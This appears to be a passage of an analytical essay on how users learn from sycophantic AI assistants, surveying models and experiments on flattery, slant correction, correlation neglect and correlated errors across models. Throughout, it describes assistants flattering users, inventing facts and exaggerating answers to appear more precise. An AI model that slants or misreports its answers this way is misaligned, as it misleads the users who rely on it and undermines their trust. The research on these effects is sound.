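Suppose that *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0, and an assistant's answers have an accuracy of 0.3. The assistant starts adding one tenth of the user's own view to each answer, with everything measured on the same scale. Its accuracy rises slightly, to 0.32, because her view contains a little information. Its correlation with her reasoning rises from 0.06 to 0.16, and her trust in it rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Because she judges the assistant by how much it agrees with her, she trusts it more for behaviour that the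 informed user treats as a warning.

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that whether a company can make its assistant look more reliable by having it agree with users depends on how users check the answers. In their model, a company advertises a precise assistant, but the assistant may be less precise on the user's topic. The user knows how the company would design a less precise assistant to answer, and uses each answer to judge whether hers is as precise as advertised.

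An honest assistant with good information moves further from the user's starting view than one with poor information, so a poorly informed assistant has to exaggerate to pass for a well-informed one. Suppose the well-informed assistant's honest answers have twice the variance of the poorly informed one's. If nobody checks the answers, the poorly informed assistant looks best when it moves 41% further from the user's starting view than its evidence warrants. If the user checks every answer against the truth, and the well-informed assistant's estimates account for 80% of the variation in the truth, the poorly informed assistant still looks best when it exaggerates by 15%.

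Sycophancy appears when the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. Checks hurt the less precise assistant, so it gains by keeping some answers close to what she already believes. Cheng and Reshidi prove that honest reporting is never optimal for the less precise assistant, however she checks its answers. In their model, the company commits to its policy and cares only about looking precise, so the result describes an incentive rather than what any actual company does. It still shows that how a user tests an assistant can influence what it tells her.

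### Why unlimited evidence may not bring agreement

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that two people may never come to agree, however long they see the same evidence, if each is even slightly unsure how to read it. Economists often assume that enough shared evidence will lead people to agree.

Inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme would treat radioactive residue at one site as strong evidence that the programme exists, and residue at three sites as stronger evidence. But if they find residue everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments. More of the same signal can make someone less sure of the conclusion, because it is also evidence about how reliable the source is.

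Suppose a state of the world is either A or B, and each signal points to one or the other. After very many signals, a person knows the share ρ that point to A. What she concludes depends on how likely she thought that share was in each state. If *f*(ρ | A) and *f*(ρ | B) are the densities she gave it beforehand, her odds approach

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{f(\rho\mid A)}{f(\rho\mid B)}$$

The number of signals does not appear in this formula. Once she knows the share, she learns nothing more from further signals. If the ratio of densities is neither zero nor infinite, her posterior still depends on her prior.

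In one of their examples, two people start with probabilities of one third and two thirds for A. Each is almost sure how reliable the signals are, but their estimates differ slightly. Suppose the first expects 60% of the signals to be right and the second 70%, each to within one percentage point, and each leaves a 1% chance that the signals are uninformative. If 60% of the signals point to A, the first person's odds on A rise by a factor of about 5,000. The second thought that share very unlikely whether or not A is true, so she decides that the signals are uninformative and keeps her prior. Whatever the share, at least one of them fails to learn, and as their doubts about the signals shrink towards zero, their final beliefs still differ by at least about a third. Before seeing the signals, each is nearly certain that she will learn the truth and the other will not.

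Acemoglu and colleagues also show that this result has limits. When the doubts are small, the two people's beliefs can come very close together and stay there for a long time before they diverge. In one standard case, disagreement can last if large errors about the signals are only moderately unlikely, but it disappears if their probability falls off as fast as in a normal distribution.

An assistant's flattery can produce the same kind of disagreement without such fine distinctions. Suppose two informed users start from even odds on a true claim and always voice doubt about it. Their assistant invents facts and has a sycophancy rate of π = 0.5, so 70% of its reports oppose the claim. The first user thinks low rates are more likely, with a prior density that falls linearly to zero at π = 1 and a mean of one third. The second thinks high rates are more likely, with a prior density that rises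 linearly from zero at π = 0 and a mean of two thirds. The first user ends up 69% sure that the claim is false, and the second 43% sure. Both correctly forecast that 70% of further reports will oppose the claim, so neither has any reason to change her mind.

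## A user who expects some slant but gets the amount wrong

The naive user expects no flattery, and the informed user works out the rate of flattery from the answers. Many real users are probably somewhere in between, knowing that assistants tend to take their side and making a rough allowance for it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions and found users who had detected sycophancy by comparing chatbots or by testing whether one chatbot's answers were consistent. Some had their own theories about its causes. But a user can know that an assistant is slanted without knowing by how much, so the allowance can be too small or too large.

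### One piece of advice

Conlon and Schwardmann describe such a user in an appendix to their paper. She is trying to estimate a number, such as how much of $1,000 to put into a stock fund, and she has told the assistant whether she leans high or low. The assistant has its own noisy estimate of the right number. It dislikes misreporting that estimate but also likes to lean her way, and its best compromise is to shift the answer by a fixed amount:

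$$\text{answer}=\text{truth}+\text{noise}\pm\text{slant}$$

The sign is plus if she leans high and minus if she leans low. She removes the slant she expects, then averages the result with her initial estimate. She gives the advice a weight *w*, which is larger when she is less sure of her own view and when she thinks the assistant's information is better.

Now take two users who lean in opposite directions and whose initial estimates differ by *G*. If β is the actual slant and β̂ is the slant they expect, one answer each changes the gap between them, on average, by

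$$w\,\bigl[\,2(\beta-\hat\beta)-G\,\bigr]$$

Both users hear about the same truth, which pulls their beliefs together, but the unexpected part of the slant pushes each user's belief away from the other's. Their beliefs move further apart only if this unexpected part is more than half the original gap between them, whatever weight the users give the advice.

Suppose the right amount to invest is $500, but one user leans towards $600 and another towards $400. Both expect the assistant to slant its advice by $40 towards their own view, so they correct for that and average the result with their initial estimate. If the slant is really $60, the first user hears $560, corrects it to $520 and settles on $560. The second settles on $440, so the gap between them shrinks from $200 to $120. If the slant is $160, they settle on $610 and $390, and the gap grows to $220.

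### Repeated advice

Conlon and Schwardmann stop after one answer, but their assumptions also determine what happens if the user keeps asking. Suppose that the noise is independent each time, that she always leans the same way and that she never revises her allowance. The noise averages out, her initial estimate counts for less and less, and she approaches

$$\text{truth}\pm(\beta-\hat\beta)$$

The user becomes certain of a number that is wrong by exactly the amount of slant she failed to expect. In the example, if her first estimate and each answer have a standard deviation of $100, she will put her margin of error at $10 after 99 answers, but her actual error could be $120.

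| Actual slant (both expect $40) | Gap after one answer | Long-run estimate, leaning high | Long-run estimate, leaning low |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $60 | $460 | $540 |
| $40 | $100 | $500 | $500 |
| $60 | $120 | $520 | $480 |
| $160 | $220 | $620 | $380 |

With a slant of $60, the two users' beliefs immediately move closer together and stay closer, but both users remain permanently wrong. So convergence is poor evidence that they have allowed for the slant correctly. The first row shows that an honest assistant can mislead a suspicious user, because she subtracts a slant that isn't there. Her error may be smaller if she tells the assistant her latest leaning each time, since over-correcting eventually makes her lean the other way.

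A user who is unsure of the slant at least knows that her estimate may be off. Suppose she leans high and thinks the slant is about $40, give or take $20, when it is really $60. However much advice she gets, she can't tell a high true value from a large slant, so she settles on about $523, give or take $20. Her estimate is no better than that of the user who was certain the slant was $40.

On a yes-or-no question, misjudging the amount of slant doesn't change the user's final belief unless the misjudgement is large enough to reverse it, whereas when she is estimating a quantity, a slightly larger misjudgement always produces a slightly larger error. In the running example, suppose the assistant sometimes ignores the facts and reports against the claim, and the user expects this 10% of the time. She then expects 54% of reports to support the claim if it is true and 36% if it is false. If the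 assistant actually does this 20% of the time, a true claim gets 48% support, which is closer to 54%, so she eventually becomes certain that it is true. If it does this 30% of the time, the claim gets 42% support, which is closer to 36%, so she becomes certain that it is false. Her conclusion switches when the actual rate is about 25%.

The limit on her error also depends on the slant having a fixed size. An assistant might lean further as her estimate becomes more extreme. Suppose it shifts each answer by half the distance from some neutral point to her current estimate, and she doesn't correct for this. Her estimate will end up twice as far from the neutral point as the truth is. If the assistant shifts each answer by the whole distance or more, her estimate will move away from the neutral point without limit.

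### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether AI advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Each of 1,510 US adults made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. The decisions included splitting money between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, sharing $3 with a stranger and choosing how many dull counting jobs to do for pay. The researchers used nearly all the tasks from an earlier study, so they couldn't pick the ones most likely to give a striking result.

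Participants first said which way they were leaning. For about a third of the decisions, they then chose without any advice. For the rest, just over 10,000 decisions, they first talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes. Half of these conversations were with an ordinary chatbot, whose instructions were meant to imitate products like ChatGPT. The other half were with a version with one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

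The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a point if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it, and 62% of the points it raised were supportive. Another language model did the counting, and its judgments matched those of human raters 79% of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another.

Even so, the advice brought people's choices closer together. Without a chatbot, the average choices of those who leaned high and those who leaned low were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. It widened by a marginally significant amount in one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

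Part of this convergence may be an artefact. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and if a conversation simply makes people less consistent, some will switch sides and the groups will look more alike. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with participants' certainty about which option was better, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations, which was still clearly different from zero.

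The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument than an opposing one. It removed almost all the convergence. Choices were only 0.03 standard deviations closer together than with no chatbot, a difference not significantly different from zero. Sycophancy therefore pushed people apart, but not enough to outweigh whatever was bringing them together.

After making a choice, participants also said how sure they were that the best decision lay above or below a given point. With the more sycophantic chatbot, these judgments moved apart by 0.12 standard deviations, even though the choices did not. These judgments are the experiment's closest measure of the beliefs in the theories of flattered users, and greater sycophancy affected them as the theories predict.

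Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most (82.3%) predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge, and only 10% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. They asked the experts about sycophancy first, which may have made the predictions more pessimistic.

People with different tastes should make different choices, so convergence isn't necessarily an improvement. But on the seven tasks that had a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced the average error by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made people more confident in their decisions, both on these tasks and on the others. The more sycophantic chatbot raised confidence at least as much, but its effect on accuracy was less clear and disappeared in one of the two analyses.

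### Whether people had allowed for the slant

On average, the participants moved away from the view they were leaning towards, even though most of the points favoured it. A naive user who treated every point as a fair sample of the arguments would have moved further towards it. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that participants expected a certain amount of flattery and discounted it, but reacted when they got more or less than usual.

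Their formula gives rough estimates if we suppose that people judged the ordinary chatbot's slant correctly on average. To close a fifth of the gap, they must have given its advice a weight of about 0.21. The more sycophantic version must then have slanted its answers by about 0.44 standard deviations more than they expected, not far below the 0.51 at which choices would have moved apart. If they kept consulting it without ever changing their allowance, people who leaned in opposite directions would end up about 0.87 standard deviations apart, each certain of a different answer. Other combinations of weight and misjudgement would fit the results equally well, so these figures only illustrate how an assistant that seems harmless after three minutes could keep people apart indefinitely.

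The best evidence that people learn how much to discount comes from comparing frequent and infrequent users. The ordinary chatbot brought choices 0.26 standard deviations closer among participants who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among the others. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that infrequent users underestimate sycophancy.

The results for the more sycophantic chatbot suggest another explanation. Its extra slant undid 0.23 standard deviations of convergence among frequent users but only 0.06 among infrequent ones. In the model, the effect of extra slant depends only on how much weight a user gives the advice. Infrequent users therefore seem to have given the chatbot's advice less weight, whatever it said, and they also found the conversations less useful. Once the formula accounts for this lower weight, there is no sign that infrequent users misjudged the slant more than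 frequent users did, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

Even if people correctly allow for sycophancy on average, the experiment is weak evidence about someone who spends weeks discussing one idea. Each conversation lasted about three minutes and contained about nine messages, and participants then moved on to an unrelated decision. By contrast, Chandra and colleagues' simulated users voiced their opinion on the same claim 100 times. The experiment's decisions were also mostly about small sums of money, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake.

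The choice of model doesn't explain the difference between this experiment and the reported cases of delusion. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned each conversation to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-4o, the model behind most of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues could identify, brought choices 0.18 standard deviations closer. GPT-5.2 brought them 0.24 closer, but the difference between the models was not significant. When told to build confidence, GPT-4o still produced some convergence, while GPT-5.2 produced none. The length and subject of the conversations and the people having them are more likely explanations.

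Longer studies don't yet fill the gap. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for three weeks, but the finding in its title is about how they experienced contact with other people, not how accurate their beliefs were.

### How much slant there is to expect

A rough allowance would work reasonably well if every assistant were slanted by about the same amount. To compare assistants, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. These included models behind the leading chatbots in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. All 102 gave more supporting than opposing points. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version told to build confidence. Sycophancy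 has shown no significant trend since 2024.

Market pressure may not change this soon. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were no more eager to use it again.

Those comparisons cover first replies to one set of economic decisions, and sycophancy varies more across topics. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations from March and April 2026 in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison 2026). A user who had learned how much sycophancy to expect by asking about other topics would allow for too little when she asked about her marriage.

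The user's allowance for slant can also go out of date. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. Someone who had adjusted to the older model would discount the newer one's answers too much until she noticed the change.

Published test scores do not help a user much in deciding how much slant to allow for, because the tests measure different things. The SycEval benchmark ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while the ELEPHANT benchmark ranks Gemini as the least. SycEval tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, and ELEPHANT tests whether it protects the user's self-image. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that scores can change substantially when a user phrases the same input as a question instead of an assertion. The scores also usually depend on an automated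 judge whose ratings nobody has checked against human perceptions of sycophancy.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) varied an assistant's sycophancy to see how people would respond. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. It agreed 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first and 89.5% when told to put agreement first. The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one of these three versions or a fourth, more mildly sycophantic one.

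Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions, though with about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. People who used the accuracy-first version were more likely than those who used the default to become less confident, and they rated it as less trustworthy. Users would react this way if they expected the usual flattery and discounted a franker assistant's answers to correct for it. But the accuracy-first version was also instructed to point out problems in people's reasoning, which could have lowered their confidence even if they made no such correction.

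### Advice from an unexplained source

Conlon and Schwardmann assume in their model that people weigh advice by Bayes' rule and are wrong only about the slant. In their age-guessing experiment, Kovach and colleagues measured how people revise their beliefs when the advice can't be sycophantic, because the AI knew nothing about the participant's opinion. Each participant judged 160 faces, which produced 60,252 usable pairs of beliefs from before and after the AI's recommendation.

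The recommendations were right 76% of the time. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the participant's own, "more likely over 21" should have multiplied the odds that the person was over 21 by 2.75, and "more likely under 21" should have divided them by 4, but the participants' beliefs changed quite differently.

Participants who were nearly sure reacted far more to disagreement than to agreement. Among those at least 90% sure that someone was over 21, agreement from the AI changed the average belief by less than one percentage point. Among those who gave a face at most a 10% chance of being over 21, disagreement raised the average belief from 2.5% to 31.8%. Starting from 2.5%, Bayes' rule gives only about 6.6%. When the AI contradicted participants whose belief was close to 50%, the average change was about eight points, although Bayes' rule would produce some of its largest changes in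 that range.

Telling participants how accurate the AI was didn't alter these patterns. Half of them learned that it was right about 76% of the time, and how accurate it was for each age group. They revised their beliefs in much the same way as those who weren't told. At the end, the informed participants estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, and the others at 67%.

The generalised Bayes' rule that Kovach and colleagues tested lets people give too much or too little weight to the advice and to their own opinion, but it captured only 42% of the predictable variation in the averages. A rule called *weighted inertial updating* captured 95% in its more flexible form. It assumes that people take a recommendation to mean that the probability should be above or below some threshold. They leave their belief alone if it already satisfies that condition, and otherwise move part of the way to the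 threshold. If *p* is someone's probability that a person is over 21, the fitted rule after an "over 21" recommendation is

$$\text{new belief}=\begin{cases}0.59\,p+0.41\times 0.68 & \text{if } p<0.68\\[2pt] p & \text{if } p\ge 0.68\end{cases}$$

After an "under 21" recommendation, anyone above 41% moves towards 41% in the same way. A third rule did almost as well, at 91%. It assumes that people always move a fixed fraction of the way towards a belief typical of the recommendation they received. No single rule described everyone. When Kovach and colleagues sorted participants into two types, the generalised Bayesian rule was the better fit for about a third of them and the inertial rule for about two thirds.

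Conlon and Schwardmann's data don't support a different explanation of why a sycophantic chatbot might bring people together, which is based on the inertial rule. Under that rule, people ignore points that support their view and respond to points against it, so even a few opposing points would moderate their views. In the conversations Conlon and Schwardmann studied, supporting and opposing points had roughly equal and opposite associations with people's choices, and if anything the association was slightly stronger for supporting points. People may treat an argument differently from a verdict given without reasons, or may respond more to supporting points when they are less sure of themselves.

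The inertial rule also can't describe how people learn over a long conversation. Suppose someone applied it to a series of reports on a single claim. Agreement would never make her more than 68% sure, and once she had heard enough from both sides, her belief would stay between 41% and 68%. Neither a flatterer repeating a falsehood nor an impartial assistant reporting the truth could make her certain. Brooks and Torres did become convinced, so at least some people respond to repeated agreement in a way the rule doesn't describe. Kovach and colleagues' participants saw only one recommendation about each face, so the experiment could not show how they would respond to more.

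## A user who counts the same evidence more than once

A second recommendation should raise a user's confidence as much as the first only if it rests on separate evidence. Suppose an assistant forms one judgement about a claim, is right 60% of the time, and repeats that judgement whenever the user asks. If she starts from even odds, asks ten times and treats the answers as independent, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 each time and ends at 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. She is then 98.3% confident but still wrong 40% of the time, because she has heard one judgement ten times. This happens even though the assistant has not flattered her, invented anything or selected facts to suit anyone.

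Economists call her mistake *correlation neglect*: treating pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. Her model of the assistant is misspecified because it assumes that every answer is a fresh judgement. A user who knew how the assistant worked would update on the first answer and ignore the other nine.

### Asking one assistant again

Real chatbots vary their answers, which can disguise the repetition. Suppose an assistant has a favoured answer to each question, which is right 60% of the time, and gives it nine times in ten. Any single answer is then right 58% of the time. A user who knows all this can ask repeatedly to find out which answer the assistant favours, but her confidence in that answer will never rise above 60%. If she asks 50 times, the answers will split about 45 to 5. A user who treats them as independent, each with a 58% chance of being right, will put the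 odds on the favoured answer at about 400,000 to 1, although it is wrong 40% of the time.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), researchers showed people ten answers to the same prompt. Some participants treated consistency as a sign of accuracy, and one said ten outputs gave "a little bit more confirmation". Another said disagreement would lower their trust. This is a sounder use of repetition, because disagreement can reveal that a model has no settled answer.

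### Asking several assistants

A different company's assistant can be a better check, as it was for Allan Brooks, who lost his certainty after Gemini contradicted ChatGPT. But the second assistant can only correct mistakes that it doesn't share with the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of multiple-choice questions (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% by chance). More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a second opinion is less likely to catch the mistakes they still make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models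 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts such overlap into a number of independent opinions. If *n* opinions have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 means that no number of assistants is worth more than two.

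In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which judged how one sentence bears logically on another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

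That objection doesn't apply to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which used questions with checkable answers. Among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is expected because any surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, but the correlation among human forecasters is usually only 0.1 to 0.3.

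| Measurement | Average error correlation | Worth of 3 assistants | Worth of 10 | Most that any number is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters (middle of the usual range) | 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Chen, harder test | 0.38 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Chen, easier tests | 0.46 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

For the user of the running example, what matters is how often assistants are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

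$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two assistants are each wrong 40% of the time and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.39, both are wrong 25% of the time, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. When they agree, they are right 64% of the time, but a user who neglects the correlation would estimate 69%.

The gap between her confidence and her accuracy grows as she consults more assistants. Suppose she could ask an unlimited number of them, and the share that is right varied across questions according to a beta distribution, a common model for proportions. She would always be certain of the majority's answer, but it would be wrong on 37% of questions, only slightly better than a single assistant's 40%.

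Choosing assistants from different developers helps less than a user might hope. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect whether each of 15 open-weight models treated a claim as true, based on the model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind of classifier, this share was slightly higher for different families. The share changed little because, by the formula, it depends on the models' own error rates as well as the correlation, and those error rates varied a great deal from pair to pair.

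Average correlations can also understate how often every model fails on the same problem. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it is based on so few problems, but a user could have asked every model about any of those 17 and never seen a correct answer.

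Complete agreement among assistants should sometimes make the user suspicious. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that when 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two advisers dissent 61% of the time. Ten independent assistants that were each right 60% of the time would all agree on only 0.6% of questions. If her assistants agree much more often than that, either the questions are easier than she thought or the assistants make the same errors.

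### How people treat agreement

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on this mistake. Participants estimated an unknown number from computer-generated signals. One group saw four independent signals. The other saw the first signal and three averages, each combining the first signal with one of the others. Both groups had the same information, but anyone in the second group who averaged the four numbers they saw would give the first signal a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%.

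The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping signals and 0.05 in the other group, on a scale where 0 is the correct Bayesian answer and 1 is complete neglect of the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann also ran a version with higher stakes, in which participants earned nearly twice as much, and the median was 0.65. In a simpler version of the task, it fell to 0. They report that most participants could do the necessary calculations, and that drawing their attention to the overlap changed their beliefs substantially. Participants could see exactly how the messages overlapped, whereas a chatbot user would have to guess how much they did.

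Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to advice from several AIs. In the main study, 260 people predicted strangers' incomes, reoffending or dating choices with advice from one, three or five AIs. The AIs were simple decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, and each was right exactly 70% of the time. Advice from three AIs instead of one raised people's accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% on incomes and from 64% to 68% on dating, but made no significant difference on reoffending. Advice from five AIs was not significantly better than advice from one on any task.

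Unanimity had a strong effect. On the income task with three AIs, participants who disagreed with the advice switched to it 84% of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 44% of the time when they were split. Participants who were right when the AIs were wrong kept their answer 60% of the time against a split panel but only 21% of the time against a unanimous one. Some of this effect is reasonable, since a unanimous panel is right more often than a divided one. Tsuchiya and Baba did not compare the switches with what a Bayesian would have done, so the results don't show how much people overcount agreement.

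People may also give AI advice too little weight, which would offset some of the double-counting. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyse a person whose own evidence overlaps with the AI's. If the AI already relies mostly on evidence she has, a more capable AI can make her less accurate, because she counts the shared part twice. The loss is small in their model, where someone who is right 75% of the time alone would drop to about 74% at worst. Using data from 643 people answering questions with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, they estimate that people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They could not tell how far people neglected the overlap, because there was too little overlap in the data.

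### An assistant that has learned from its users

Repeated evidence is hardest to detect when it came from the user. Developers train assistants partly on what people write and prefer, so an assistant may repeat a view its users already hold, and they may count the repetition as independent support. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop can leave a whole population stuck in a false belief.

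In their model, *N* − 1 users and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps making her own noisy measurements, tells the AI her overall estimate and how certain she is, and hears the AI's combined estimate in return. She assumes that the AI has learned nothing from her. The AI counts each user's stated certainty at a fraction λ₁ of its face value, and each user does the same to the AI with a fraction λ₂. The group fails to learn the true value if

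$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

Each time evidence travels from the users to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by the factor on the left. With 100 users and both fractions at 0.2, the factor is 4, so after ten round trips the earliest measurements have about a million times their original weight. New measurements can't catch up because they have always made fewer round trips. If the factor is below 1, repeated evidence loses weight with each trip, and everyone learns the truth.

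The theorem guarantees that the group's belief will be false, but the error may be small. In this example, Qiu and colleagues' equations imply that the final estimate's error is typically less than a tenth of the error in one user's first measurement, because the estimate pools the early measurements of 100 people. The group would be certain of a slightly wrong number. It would be seriously wrong only if most users shared a bias at the start.

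The condition also depends on the AI adding up its users' certainty. If the AI claimed only as much certainty as an average user, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and the group would go wrong only if users treated the AI as more certain than it claimed to be.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, which held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, another copy summarised everyone's opinions, and the agents read the summary and revised theirs. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the agents received no outside evidence and were all the same model, so the result may reflect how that model revises text more than how people learn.

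For evidence about people, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from a site that gave free access to ChatGPT, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence. A narrower range of concepts is also a weak sign of false belief, since people can discuss fewer subjects and be right about all of them.

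*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models human networks and assumes that people fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. A person's influence on the group then depends on how well connected she is as well as how accurate she is. An assistant that talks to everyone has more connections than any person could.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI to a network of this kind. Each person starts with one noisy signal and gets no further evidence. In every round, people average the beliefs of those they listen to with the AI's output, and the AI moves its output towards a weighted average of everyone's beliefs. Everyone ends up with the same belief, which is wrong to the extent that it differs from the simple average of the original signals. This happens when some signals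 count for more than others.

Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority, so its signals should have two thirds of the weight. If people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group, the majority's signals get 76% of the weight even without an AI. As the groups become more separate, this figure approaches 80%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, if both groups rely equally on an AI whose training gives the majority more than 80% of the weight, the AI always makes the error worse. Favouring the minority in training can help when the groups are moderately separate, but it may overcorrect when they mix freely and can also do harm when they hardly mix.

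A developer rarely knows how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any range of training weights would improve on having no AI in every case they consider. Such a range exists if the AI updates slowly enough, but not if it updates faster than a certain threshold, because it then keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced. A fast-updating AI can still help one population, but the same design may mislead another.

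They find that separate AIs for separate topics, each trained on the group with first-hand knowledge, always reduce the error. Replacing them with a single AI increases the error on at least one topic. The comparison favours the specialised AIs, since their designers know who is informed. The comparison also gives uninformed people an initial belief of zero, which the network averages in as though it were evidence.

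## A user who is wrong about what the assistant is good at

A user can understand exactly how an assistant chooses its answers and still be wrong about which tasks it does well. This mistake can last because she sees results only from the tasks she chooses to give it. If she wrongly thinks it is bad at tax questions, she won't ask it any, so she won't find out that it is good at them.

Berk's theorem applies to someone who observes data but can't affect it. Esponda and Pouzo's Berk–Nash equilibrium describes where a person's beliefs and behaviour can settle when each affects the other.

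### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The user chooses among actions, such as giving a task to the assistant or doing it herself. Each action *a* has a true distribution of results, *Q*(· | *a*), which she doesn't know. Her model is a set of candidate distributions, *Q*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *a*), one for each possible value of an unknown quantity θ, such as the assistant's ability.

Suppose she takes each action *a* a share σ(*a*) of the time. How badly a candidate fits her data is then a weighted average of its divergences:

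$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\bigr)$$

An action she never takes has no weight, so a candidate can be badly wrong about that action and still fit perfectly. The shares σ are a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief about θ under which every action she takes is the best one available, and which gives probability only to values of θ that minimize *K*(σ, θ).

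Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the user's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may not converge. In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. He sells 34 units on average at the lower price and 2 at the higher one, so the lower price brings in more revenue (68 against 20). He believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but every line he considers possible is too flat. After a long spell at the lower price, his best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the higher one, so he raises the price. Once he has charged the higher price for long enough, his best-fitting lines predict at least 26 sales at the lower one, so he cuts it again. He never stops switching, and the only equilibrium is a mixture in which he charges 10 one time in 36.

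### A delegation example

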